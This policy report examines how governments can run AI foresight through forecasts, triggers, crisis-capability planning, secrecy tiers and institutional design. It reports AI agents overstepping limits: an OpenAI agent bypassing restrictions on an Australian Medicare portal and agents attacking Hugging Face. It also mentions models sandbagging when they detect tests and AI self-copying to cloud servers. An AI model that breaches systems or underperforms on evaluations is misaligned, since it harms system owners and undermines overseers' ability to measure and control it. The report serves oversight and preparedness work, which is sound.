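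Nobody can yet check how accurate the long-range forecasts are, and they disagree widely. In June 2026 the same panel's experts put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, if it comes this century, and its superforecasters put it at 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They defined AGI as AI that does better than leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a median date of mid-2028 for a less demanding milestone, AI that a company would value above all its human programmers.

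A ministry can use forecasts for the next year as a rough guide, provided it takes a group's median, compares it with the trend and keeps a record of the errors. It should not build a ten-year programme around a particular date. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, since the 2022 tournament found no relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

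Frequent forecasts are becoming cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI systems can now answer forecasting questions quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on a running test of forecasting skill. But AI systems have not shown the same skill on conditional questions, such as how a new rule would change the chance of an accident, which matter most to a government choosing between policies.

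### Measuring continuously

A government can shorten the delay by testing models continuously and publishing the trends. AISI published trends from its own tests in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, so officials could work from a measured rate of progress instead of relying on the companies' announcements.

The report's eight-month doubling time was soon out of date for cyber skills. A department that planned on eight months when the true figure was four would expect 2.8-fold growth in a year, but the actual growth would be 8-fold. Because AISI was still testing, it could warn people of the change within months, whereas a single study in 2025 would have left them with the wrong rate.

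Continuous testing requires new tests to be written regularly. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was meant to be hard when it appeared in 2020, and GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent three years later, and most leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes between them. Models may also have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option from MMLU 57 per cent of the time. They recommend secret questions, tests that change every month, and permanent funding for independent testers.

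Test scores are also the easiest data on AI progress to collect. Epoch AI suggests that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data on them. A government is well placed to collect such data, since it can count the AI-assisted frauds that police record or ask firms which jobs they have stopped filling. These figures take longer to arrive than test scores, but they are more relevant to ministers' decisions.

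### Interim updates

Organisers can also update parts of a long report between editions. The International AI Safety Report published its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. AI capabilities advanced too quickly for a yearly report, so it also published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and their risks and the other on safeguards.

The two updates helped less than they could have because they came so close together. Readers waited eight and a half months for the first one, long enough for the time horizon to grow more than 4-fold at the faster doubling rate, compared with 8-fold over a full year. Publishing the two updates at even four-month intervals would have kept the growth between publications to 2-fold, without any extra writing.

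Britain's 2026 rewrite of its scenarios mostly replaced evidence and narratives, so the office could publish a few pages of new evidence every four months and rebuild the full set every two or three years. Departments that had built workshops around the scenarios would not have to start again with each update.

Fewer people have time to review an interim update, and readers may keep citing the main document without knowing that its writers have changed their minds. Each update should therefore list the statements in the main document that no longer hold.

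### Triggers and the European alert

A regular update comes out on a set date whether or not anything has happened. A trigger is an event or measurement, agreed in advance, that starts a review or an action.

AI companies already use their own triggers. OpenAI's safety framework rates models by level of risk and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. During 2025 OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. But a company can also remove a trigger it controls. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, so forecasters who had predicted the persuasion rating could not find out whether they were right.

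The EU AI Act gives a similar role to people outside the companies. Its scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's stricter class for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission may then use its powers to request documents, examine the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

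Responsibility for the alert is clear, but its threshold is a matter of judgement, which lets the panel report a danger that nobody listed beforehand. Article 90, which creates the alert, sets no deadline for the Commission to respond, so an alert could go unanswered for months.

Another rule in the same Act is more specific because it sets a threshold, a responsible party and a deadline. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold can gradually miss models that deserve attention.

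Companies have used triggers, but there is little sign that governments have. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to challenge it for years, yet Sarma and colleagues observe that policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the EU's rules on reporting incidents but mentions no alert from the scientific panel. Article 90 does not require alerts to be published, so the panel may have sent one privately.

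### Using forecasts to build scenarios

In a RAND review published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues examined surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and found that forecasts from all three had moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In one large survey, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The researchers consider the overall shift towards earlier dates a real signal, along with the growth in computing power and investment, but have little confidence in any particular date.

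They therefore advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have major consequences and needs long preparation. A ministry could treat early AGI in the same way. It might write one scenario in which AI does most programming by 2028 and another in which that doesn't happen until the 2040s, then ask what it would regret not having started in each. Government AI testers would be useful in both scenarios, while a large retraining scheme might be urgent in the first but premature in the second.

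The review also matches the timing of a policy to the evidence it needs:

- Security measures should respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before people use it widely.
- Support for research and innovation should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it.

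This division is useful because none of the three departments could work out when to act from a single date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change if a government restricted chip exports. In 2020, experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues already put making forecasts useful for action among their highest priorities, though only 12 people completed the survey.

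The RAND report's summary recommends explicit triggers, for example when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people cannot specify thresholds well in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger starts a review and leaves the decision to a person.

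Planners should be careful when attaching probabilities to the resulting scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that its panel gave slow AI progress a 28 per cent chance. A reader objected that panel members had only judged which of three scenarios would best match reality, which is a weaker claim than saying that one would come true. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

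The review's text went out of date quickly. Language models drafted most of it between October and December 2025, and the researchers checked and revised the drafts. In that period, four companies released major models within 25 days. Review and publication took until April, so faster drafting removed only part of the delay. One chapter gives a model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, as roughly 85 per cent, but a table in the next chapter still rates frontier models well below expert level on it. The table gives the same rating for FrontierMath. By September, Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of that test saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

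### Planning for the response

Mengesha and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that governments put less effort into predicting AI crises and more into the capabilities they would need in one. Their example is influenza, which topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Britain's preparations for it did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, so they worked badly against Covid-19.

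The team listed 65 capabilities, which it defined as things a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. It then collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, it looked for scenarios that differed as much as possible on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm.

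Raters then consider each capability in each scenario. For example, the table shows how a rater might judge the usefulness of cutting off an unreleased model's computing power after it has copied itself to rented cloud servers.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Does the capability meet a need in this scenario? | Yes |
| Could a competent government use it without preparation? | No, it would need legal powers and contacts at the cloud companies |
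| Would the response fail without it? | Yes |
| How effective would it be, from 1 to 3? | 3 |
| How much would it harm others, from 1 to 3? | 2, because other customers might lose their service |

A government can then rank the capabilities by whatever rule suits it. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it meets a need and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm to others. The capabilities that count in the most scenarios come first, and the government doesn't have to estimate how likely each scenario is.

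In the pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Both did less well when the team counted only measures that could decide the outcome of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then counted in one of the 28 scenarios (4 per cent), while containing an AI system already in use counted in nine (32 per cent). All but one of the capabilities would usually need preparation before the crisis.

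These results are very tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and did the rating itself. A full exercise would cover 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs. At five minutes a pair, one person would need about 150 hours, so a government could use several raters if it divided the work among them.

The approach should stay useful for longer than a forecast, because a government will need to know who can order a shutdown whether the crisis comes in 2027 or 2035. The ratings can still go out of date. Cutting off computing power works against a model that needs a data centre, but not against one that runs on thousands of home computers. The list also depends on which scenarios the team collects. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, and they continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.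 Mengesha and colleagues concede that their scenarios resemble the British Take-Off future more than the Slow Burn one.

They also leave out triggers, which they call "a real limit". A government can use their method to conclude that it should be able to cut off an AI system's computing power, but not to decide whether to pay for a team to do this now or wait until AI systems are more capable.

### A trigger that ignores most of the noise

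Officials who follow every new result may end up reacting to noise. Even one group's forecasts can change a lot within months. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance that AI would surpass the best human programmers by 2027, but within weeks Lifland had moved his own estimate to a later date. By the end of 2025 their colleague Kokotajlo expected an automated programmer in late 2029, and three months later he expected it in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Forecasters should revise their views like this, but a ministry that rewrote its plans each time could not carry them out.

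A government can avoid this by having analysts watch all the results but officials change the plan only when a trigger is met. Suppose a ministry has put off creating an emergency team that could order cloud companies to cut off an AI agent, because current agents cannot run long projects without help. It could adopt this trigger, a more precise version of one of RAND's examples.

| Part | Rule |
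|---|---|
| Threshold | An AI model completes at least 20 of 40 unpublished software projects, each of which took skilled people two weeks or more |
| Confirmation | Within 14 days, separate testers get the same result on 40 different projects |
| Owner | One named senior official, with a named deputy |
| First response | The official opens a review within 7 days of confirmation |
| Decision | Within another 28 days, the official publishes whether the ministry will create the team, and why |
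| Renewal | The official sets a new threshold when the trigger fires, or after 12 months if it doesn't |

The confirmation step does most of the work against noise. A model that can really complete only 35 per cent of such projects would still reach 20 out of 40 by luck about 3.6 per cent of the time. That sounds safe, but if the testers examine 20 models like this in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

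1 − 0.964^20 ≈ 52%

If the model has to pass a second time on different projects, the chance of a false alarm for each model falls to 0.036 × 0.036, or about 0.13 per cent. Over 20 models, the chance of any false alarm is less than 3 per cent. A model that can complete 65 per cent of the projects would pass both times in about 97 per cent of cases, so the ministry would rarely miss a clear change. It would often miss a model that was exactly at the threshold, and would then have to wait for the next one.

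These figures are based on the assumption that success on one project is independent of success on another. In practice, a model that is good at websites will do well on all the website projects, so the testers should choose varied projects and expect somewhat more false alarms than calculated.

The whole process takes at most 49 days from the first result. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by about a third in that time, compared with 11-fold between the two sets of British scenarios. But preparing the tests would take a lot of skilled work. Eighty projects of 80 hours each come to 6,400 hours, or nearly four years' work for one person, before anyone has tested a model. The ministry could avoid most of this work by using finished private projects whose owners had recorded the hours.

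For some dangers, 14 days is too long to wait for confirmation. If a first test suggested that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the official should immediately take reversible steps that cause little disruption, such as asking the developer to delay the release for two weeks, and leave more disruptive decisions until the second result.

A trigger can also fail to fire when it should. Some models recognise when they are being tested and may underperform, and the test may measure the wrong skill. The ministry should therefore hold a review every year even if no trigger has fired, and start by checking whether one should have.

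## How should foresight handle dangerous knowledge and facts that only companies hold?

Officials who test AI models for dangerous skills, or ask experts what such models could soon do, have to decide who may see the findings. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that someone could pursue even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public, because readers then know which of them matter.

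Foresight reports can easily create attention hazards. Suppose a panel ranks 20 possible misuses of AI by how harmful and how feasible they are. Even if all 20 have already been published, an attacker who reads the ranking learns which ones specialists take seriously. Removing the technical details would not prevent this.

In a 1999 memo, which the journalist Alan Cullison later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Al-Qaeda is not known to have carried out a biological attack, so the memo is better evidence that warnings can interest attackers in such weapons than that warnings make attackers able to use them.

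Secrecy also does harm, because defenders cannot fix a weakness they don't know about. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Australian officials took several government websites offline and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Attackers could have found the same flaws.

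A simple calculation shows why a government might choose something between secrecy and publication. The risk to a typical system is roughly

exposure = chance that attackers learn of a weakness × share of systems still unprotected

The figures in this table are invented.

| Choice | Chance that attackers learn of it | Systems still unprotected | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 20% | 90% | 18% |
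| Publish everything | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Tell selected defenders | 25% | 40% | 10% |

Telling selected defenders is the best option here unless leaks raise the attackers' chance to 45 per cent. If no defence existed, every system would stay unprotected and publication would raise the exposure from 20 to 60 per cent. If the defenders were a million small firms, a government would have almost no way to reach them except by publishing.

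### What chemical and biological arms control can teach

Governments have organised foresight about dangerous chemistry and biology for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply. The OPCW's director-general appoints the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from countries that have joined the treaty. Members don't represent their governments, and can serve up to two three-year terms. The board can set up temporary working groups with outside specialists, and has used one for AI.

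The World Health Organization (WHO) has taken a less permanent approach. In 2021 it published *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, a horizon scan in which an international group of invited experts identified developments in the life sciences that might be misused and sorted them by how soon they might matter.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW, only a support unit with a handful of staff. Its members agreed in 2022 to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. One much-discussed design would combine a forum open to all member countries with a smaller expert group to write the reports. In December 2024 negotiators came close to agreeing on a package that included the mechanism, but did not reach the consensus their rules require.

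| | OPCW board | WHO scan | Biological Weapons Convention review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 25 individual experts | Invited international experts | Under negotiation; perhaps a forum for all countries and a smaller expert group |
| Publication | Reports of meetings and working groups, and a broad review of the science | One report, with general descriptions of the concerns | No reports from the planned mechanism; countries circulate their own papers |
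| Frequency | Usually meets twice a year; broad review about every five years | No fixed cycle | Treaty reviews about every five years |
| Known effect | Advice on the science behind some treaty decisions | Preceded voluntary WHO guidance in 2022 | None yet from the planned mechanism |

The OPCW board's influence is easiest to see in a dispute over chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Some countries wanted to keep the option of police using them as aerosols. By 2018 the board had concluded that the technical discussion was exhausted and that the remaining questions were about policy. In 2021 member countries voted 85 to 10 that such use was inconsistent with the convention. The board's advice made it harder to claim that the science was unsettled, but the vote also followed years of diplomacy, so nobody can say how much the advice contributed.

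The WHO scan's effect is harder to trace. The guidance published a year later dealt with the same risks, but WHO was already working on the subject, and countries were free to ignore the guidance.

A government planning AI foresight could copy the OPCW's standing membership and its practice of publishing. A standing board can answer a new question without months of recruiting first. The experience of the Biological Weapons Convention is a reason not to wait for every country to agree before starting.

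None of these bodies offers much help with unpublished facts held by a few companies. A chemist on the OPCW board can follow most of the relevant science in journals, but an outside expert on AI agents may not know how those agents have behaved recently.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending during an internal test when it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal and opened non-public files. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The timeline below comes mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Dates are in Australian time.

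| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
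| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are told |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

For about 54 days, apparently nobody knew what the agent had done. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told the government. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

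The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the Australian government had missed the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an investigation that would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

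If officials had convened a foresight panel in July to discuss whether AI agents might break into government websites, its members would have treated this as a future possibility, although it had already happened in their own country. By late August, an OpenAI employee on the panel might have known, but would probably have needed the company's permission to tell the others.

Because Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, the public heard within five days of the attack's start, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach. OpenAI agents attacked the company, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

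OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its training and testing after the Hugging Face attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have started that review much later, and Australia might have learned of its breach later too.

The two incidents show that public records are more likely to include incidents that victims can detect, but two cases are too few to show how often companies discover problems before anyone else. A forecaster who counted only disclosed attacks in early September would have missed the Medicare breach, and probably others. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents took unintended actions.

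Companies would keep their advantage even if they handed over the raw records, because searching them is expensive. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised processors, at more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. A government could more sensibly choose samples for the company to search and have independent experts check the method.

### What the Australian inquiries recommended

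The government carried out a rapid review of the breach, and a parliamentary committee examined AI more broadly. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Albanese said these included requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an unsigned blog post, quotes more cautious wording from the relevant recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

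A separate recommendation is that the government explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses. Near misses would be particularly useful for foresight. If an agent looks for a way into a hospital's records and security controls stop it, planners can learn from the report what agents may try next, even though no breach occurred.

The parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese in October and published its final report, with 46 recommendations, about seven weeks later. Its early advice was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The final report envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

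An evaluator with this access might have seen the Medicare incident in OpenAI's records by 12 August. That would have removed the 29-day delay, but not necessarily the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Australia also has limited power over a company that trains its models elsewhere. The committee suggests that such companies could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Those institutes would need the same access themselves.

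Australia is not alone in lacking this access. *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety and security by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), identifies ten gaps in regulation. One is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and others concern independent verification, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### A design in four tiers

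A ministry could combine open and restricted work by giving each its own tier, for example when it wants to know how AI agents might threaten public services over the next two years.

| Tier | Who takes part | What they produce | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | Anyone | Questions, and harms that people most want to prevent | Everyone |
| Vetted expert work | About 25 specialists, with company staff as witnesses | Judgements about threats, timing and defences | Participants and the commissioning officials |
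| Restricted annex | A few of the specialists | Details that could help an attacker, and confidential evidence | Named people who need it to act |
| Published summary | The specialists, with an independent checker | Findings, confidence, disagreements and recommendations | Everyone |

The public tier keeps foresight broad, which helps experts notice neglected concerns. Organisers should ask which services people could least do without, not how someone might attack those services. An open call for attack ideas would collect information hazards, and publishing the replies would spread them. Someone who notices a real weakness, such as a nurse, would need a private address to report it to, and staff would need to check that inbox more than once a day.

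In the vetted tier, specialists would discuss the public's questions using evidence from companies and government testers. The Chatham House Rule, which the Canadian security workshop used, would be too weak because it lets participants repeat what they hear. The ministry would need a written agreement about which facts participants must keep secret and for how long. Participants should remain free to discuss everything else.

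The specialists would then sort the findings one at a time. For each, they could ask whether attackers would learn something new from it, whether defenders can act on it, and whether they can state the conclusion without the method. They should publish by default and put a finding in the annex only if two people agree. At the end, they should also read the whole summary, since several paragraphs that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination.

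For the Medicare breach, the annex might explain how the agent got in and name other systems with the same weakness. The summary could explain the problem to citizens without showing them how to repeat the breach. It could say that an agent had already bypassed restrictions on a government website, that older public portals were most at risk, and that agencies should check theirs within 30 days.

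The ministry should decide who will receive the annex before anyone writes it. Officials had no such plan in late 2011, when a US advisory board recommended leaving key details out of two papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 found no practical way to get those details quickly to the health researchers who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March, after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in full that year.

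### Can outsiders trust work they cannot read?

Restricting a panel's work to protect dangerous facts can also hide bad analysis, because outsiders cannot tell whether the panel used poor evidence or left out a finding that embarrasses the ministry. In Australia, for example, the government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, nevertheless said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Readers could not check this claim or compare it with the failure to detect the agent.

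Officials may also want to control what is published for reasons unrelated to security. Three days after the portal went offline, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The portal's weakness was no longer exposed by then, though he may have been worried about similar systems.

The parliamentary committee faced a related complaint from Senator David Pocock, who said the prime minister's office had marked up the committee's letter before it was sent, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The committee's two chairs insisted it was working independently. The letter was meant for publication, so if Pocock is right, the markings probably had a political purpose.

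To answer this objection, someone independent of the ministry should read the annex, compare it with the summary and publish a signed statement on whether the summary is fair. The ministry could correct factual errors in the statement but not block it. A second small team could also analyse the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. Any disagreement between the teams should appear in the summary.

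Restricted forecasts can also be checked later. The panel could add random text to its forecast file, so that nobody could guess the contents, and then publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file. It would release the file when the forecasts were no longer dangerous. Anyone could then recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed the forecasts, and score them against events. The ministry should also review each restricted passage after 12 months and publish it unless there is still a specific reason not to.

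These checks make concealment harder, but they are weaker than open criticism because one independent reader will miss errors that many hostile readers would find. Organisers should therefore keep the annex short, and a ministry should be reluctant to base an expensive or permanent policy mainly on evidence that the public can't see.

### Critics and foreign experts

Vetting can exclude the people best placed to notice a mistake. Security clearance often depends on citizenship and can take months, but AI researchers move between countries and much of the important work takes place abroad. Officials might also reject someone as unreliable only because she criticises the government. Some critics would refuse to take part, because a secrecy agreement could stop them from speaking later about things they had learned elsewhere.

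Most of the work does not need clearance, though. The OPCW board includes scientists from countries that distrust each other and publishes its main reports, and Chinese and American researchers worked together on the Singapore Consensus. A ministry could admit foreign experts to the vetted tier after checking their identity, expertise and interests, and require clearance only for the annex. It should publish its criteria, give reasons for any refusal and let an independent person hear appeals. It should never refuse anyone for criticising the government or a company.

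Critics who stay outside should have a way to challenge the results. The ministry could give them a draft of the summary and four weeks to send written questions. The authors would have to answer publicly, as far as security allowed. An answer such as "the evidence is in the annex, and the independent checker has confirmed it" would not satisfy everyone, but critics would learn from it which claims depended on secret evidence.

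Some experts would still be excluded. A British or Australian ministry is unlikely to show an expert employed by the Chinese state the details of a weakness in its own systems. That may be the right decision, but the annex would then be less well informed about Chinese models, and its writers should lower their confidence accordingly.

### The interests of company experts

Company researchers know things the panel needs, but their employers may gain or lose from its conclusions. A developer might, even unintentionally, exaggerate a danger that only its own product can detect, or play down one that would delay a release. OpenAI's wish to establish the facts before telling Australia was understandable, but the company alone decided how long to take. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the parliamentary inquiry that notification was currently at their discretion, and said they would welcome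 laws requiring it.

Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice was sensible, since criminals can use agents too, but it would put more of the cost on the organisations that agents break into. A panel should hear such advice and then ask someone with no stake in the answer how to divide the cost.

For this reason, company staff serve as witnesses instead of authors in this design. They would present evidence, answer questions and correct technical errors, then leave before the panel agreed its conclusions. Everyone on the panel should declare employment, shares and research grants, because a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's money may be no more independent than an employee. Officials should declare their interests too. The Australian government, for example, wanted investment from American AI companies while it was investigating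 one of them.

A witness can still leave things out, so the panel needs ways to check. On 26 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The investigation shows that outsiders can report useful findings fairly quickly, although METR depended on access to a company's evidence to do so.

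Legal duties would make access to company information less dependent on goodwill, but they could also make staff more guarded. The rapid review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. An employee who expected a prosecution might say little to a foresight panel, or bring a lawyer.

The parliamentary committee proposes limited-use protection. Companies would have to report possible unauthorised activity to certain authorities, and regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently and punish the company on other evidence. This would encourage frank reports, but it may be hard to decide which evidence is independent. In the Medicare case, the government was not investigating until OpenAI's email arrived, so legislators would have to say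 whether server logs that officials found because of such an email counted as independent evidence. A company could protect itself from penalties by reporting first if the logs were excluded, but if they were allowed, it would still have a reason to report promptly only if the penalty for staying silent was clearly higher.

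## Which bodies should run foresight, and does it change decisions?

Four main kinds of organisation could run the four-tier design. The choice among them affects what the exercise can find out and who is likely to use the results.

| Home | Example | Main client | Evidence it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central foresight office | UK Government Office for Science | Ministers and departments | Published research, invited experts, officials' own knowledge |
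| Technical institute | UK AI Security Institute | Departments that deal with AI risks | Its own tests, including tests of unreleased models |
| Body serving the legislature | US Office of Technology Assessment, closed in 1995 | Committees of Congress | Published research, panels of outside experts |
| Outside or international body | Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation | Whoever commissions the work | Published research, and whatever participants are free to share |

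### Foresight offices and technical institutes

A central office can work with every department. The best British example of its value is a study of flooding and coastal defence. The study was part of a national foresight programme launched in 2002 by the predecessor of the Government Office for Science. Defra, the environment ministry, used the study heavily in its long-term flood strategy. Havas and colleagues report that the Treasury also credited the study with an important contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood funding at the high level set two years earlier.

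Other projects in the same programme had less effect than the flood study. A study of the electromagnetic spectrum influenced calls for research proposals, but the response was disappointing, which suggested that the field was not ready for commercial use. A study of online trust and crime may have lost influence when the responsible minister changed. The flood study had a ministry responsible for the problem and a scheduled spending decision to inform. AI affects nearly every department, so a central office would have to find a responsible department with a scheduled decision for each question.

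A central office can also build skills that are hard to recruit. Monteiro and Dal Borgo's 2023 paper for the OECD, *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, reports that the Flemish government's foresight unit in Belgium struggled to find people with foresight experience and had to train its own staff. Canada's federal foresight unit went further and in 2017 began a ten-month programme for new public servants from many departments, something a small ministry could hardly do alone.

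*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They mainly test models, but they also do research, develop standards and cooperate with other countries. The best argument for giving them a role in foresight is that they can notice change early through their own tests, as Britain's institute did when progress in cyber skills sped up. A scenario team without its own tests would have had to learn this from someone else.

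Critics say the institutes neglect subjects such as fairness and competitiveness, duplicate the work of standards bodies and are too close to industry to be impartial. Closeness to industry is probably the most serious problem for foresight. An institute without legal powers needs companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, and it could lose that access if a forecast embarrasses a developer. The EU's AI Office regulates general-purpose models as well as testing them, so it depends less on goodwill, although companies may be more guarded with a regulator.

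Testing is also expensive and answers only some foresight questions. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for the year and about a dozen staff. Even a well-funded testing body would be the wrong place to forecast how AI will change schools, because it has little reason to employ teachers.

### Why Congress closed its technology office

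Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that legislators could get technical advice from outside the executive branch. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. Committees asked for studies. OTA's staff worked on them with panels of outside experts, then set out the options without choosing between them. Its roughly 500 publications ranged from arms control in space to life-sustaining technologies for the elderly. Porter describes them as carefully reviewed and quite unbiased.

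The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was most useful when the executive branch had a stake in the answer. In the 1980s, for example, the Pentagon was promoting President Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles, and OTA's studies gave Congress an independent assessment of it.

Some Republicans saw those studies as evidence of bias. The party won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and looked for savings in Congress's own budget. It withdrew OTA's funding of a little over $20 million a year, and the office closed on 29 September 1995. OTA's opponents argued that other bodies, such as the National Academies, could do the same work, and that its studies took too long. A major study could take 18 months or more, by which time the committee that asked for it might already have voted.

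Some Republicans opposed closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and one of them, Amo Houghton, led the attempt in the House to save it. OTA's defenders answer that Congress returns to large questions such as energy and missile defence for many years, so a thorough study is usually ready in time for at least one vote. OTA's staff also briefed committees, testified at hearings and issued interim papers before they finished a report. Much of the remaining time went into outside review, which helped members of both parties trust the results.

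These answers are good for subjects that change slowly but weaker for AI. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold during an 18-month study. A new OTA would have to treat its interim papers as the main product and the long report as background. Congress evidently still wanted this kind of advice, since the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, began publishing technology assessments in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

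The politics that closed OTA are harder to guard against. Its balanced board did not protect it, because a simple majority in each house of Congress controlled its budget.

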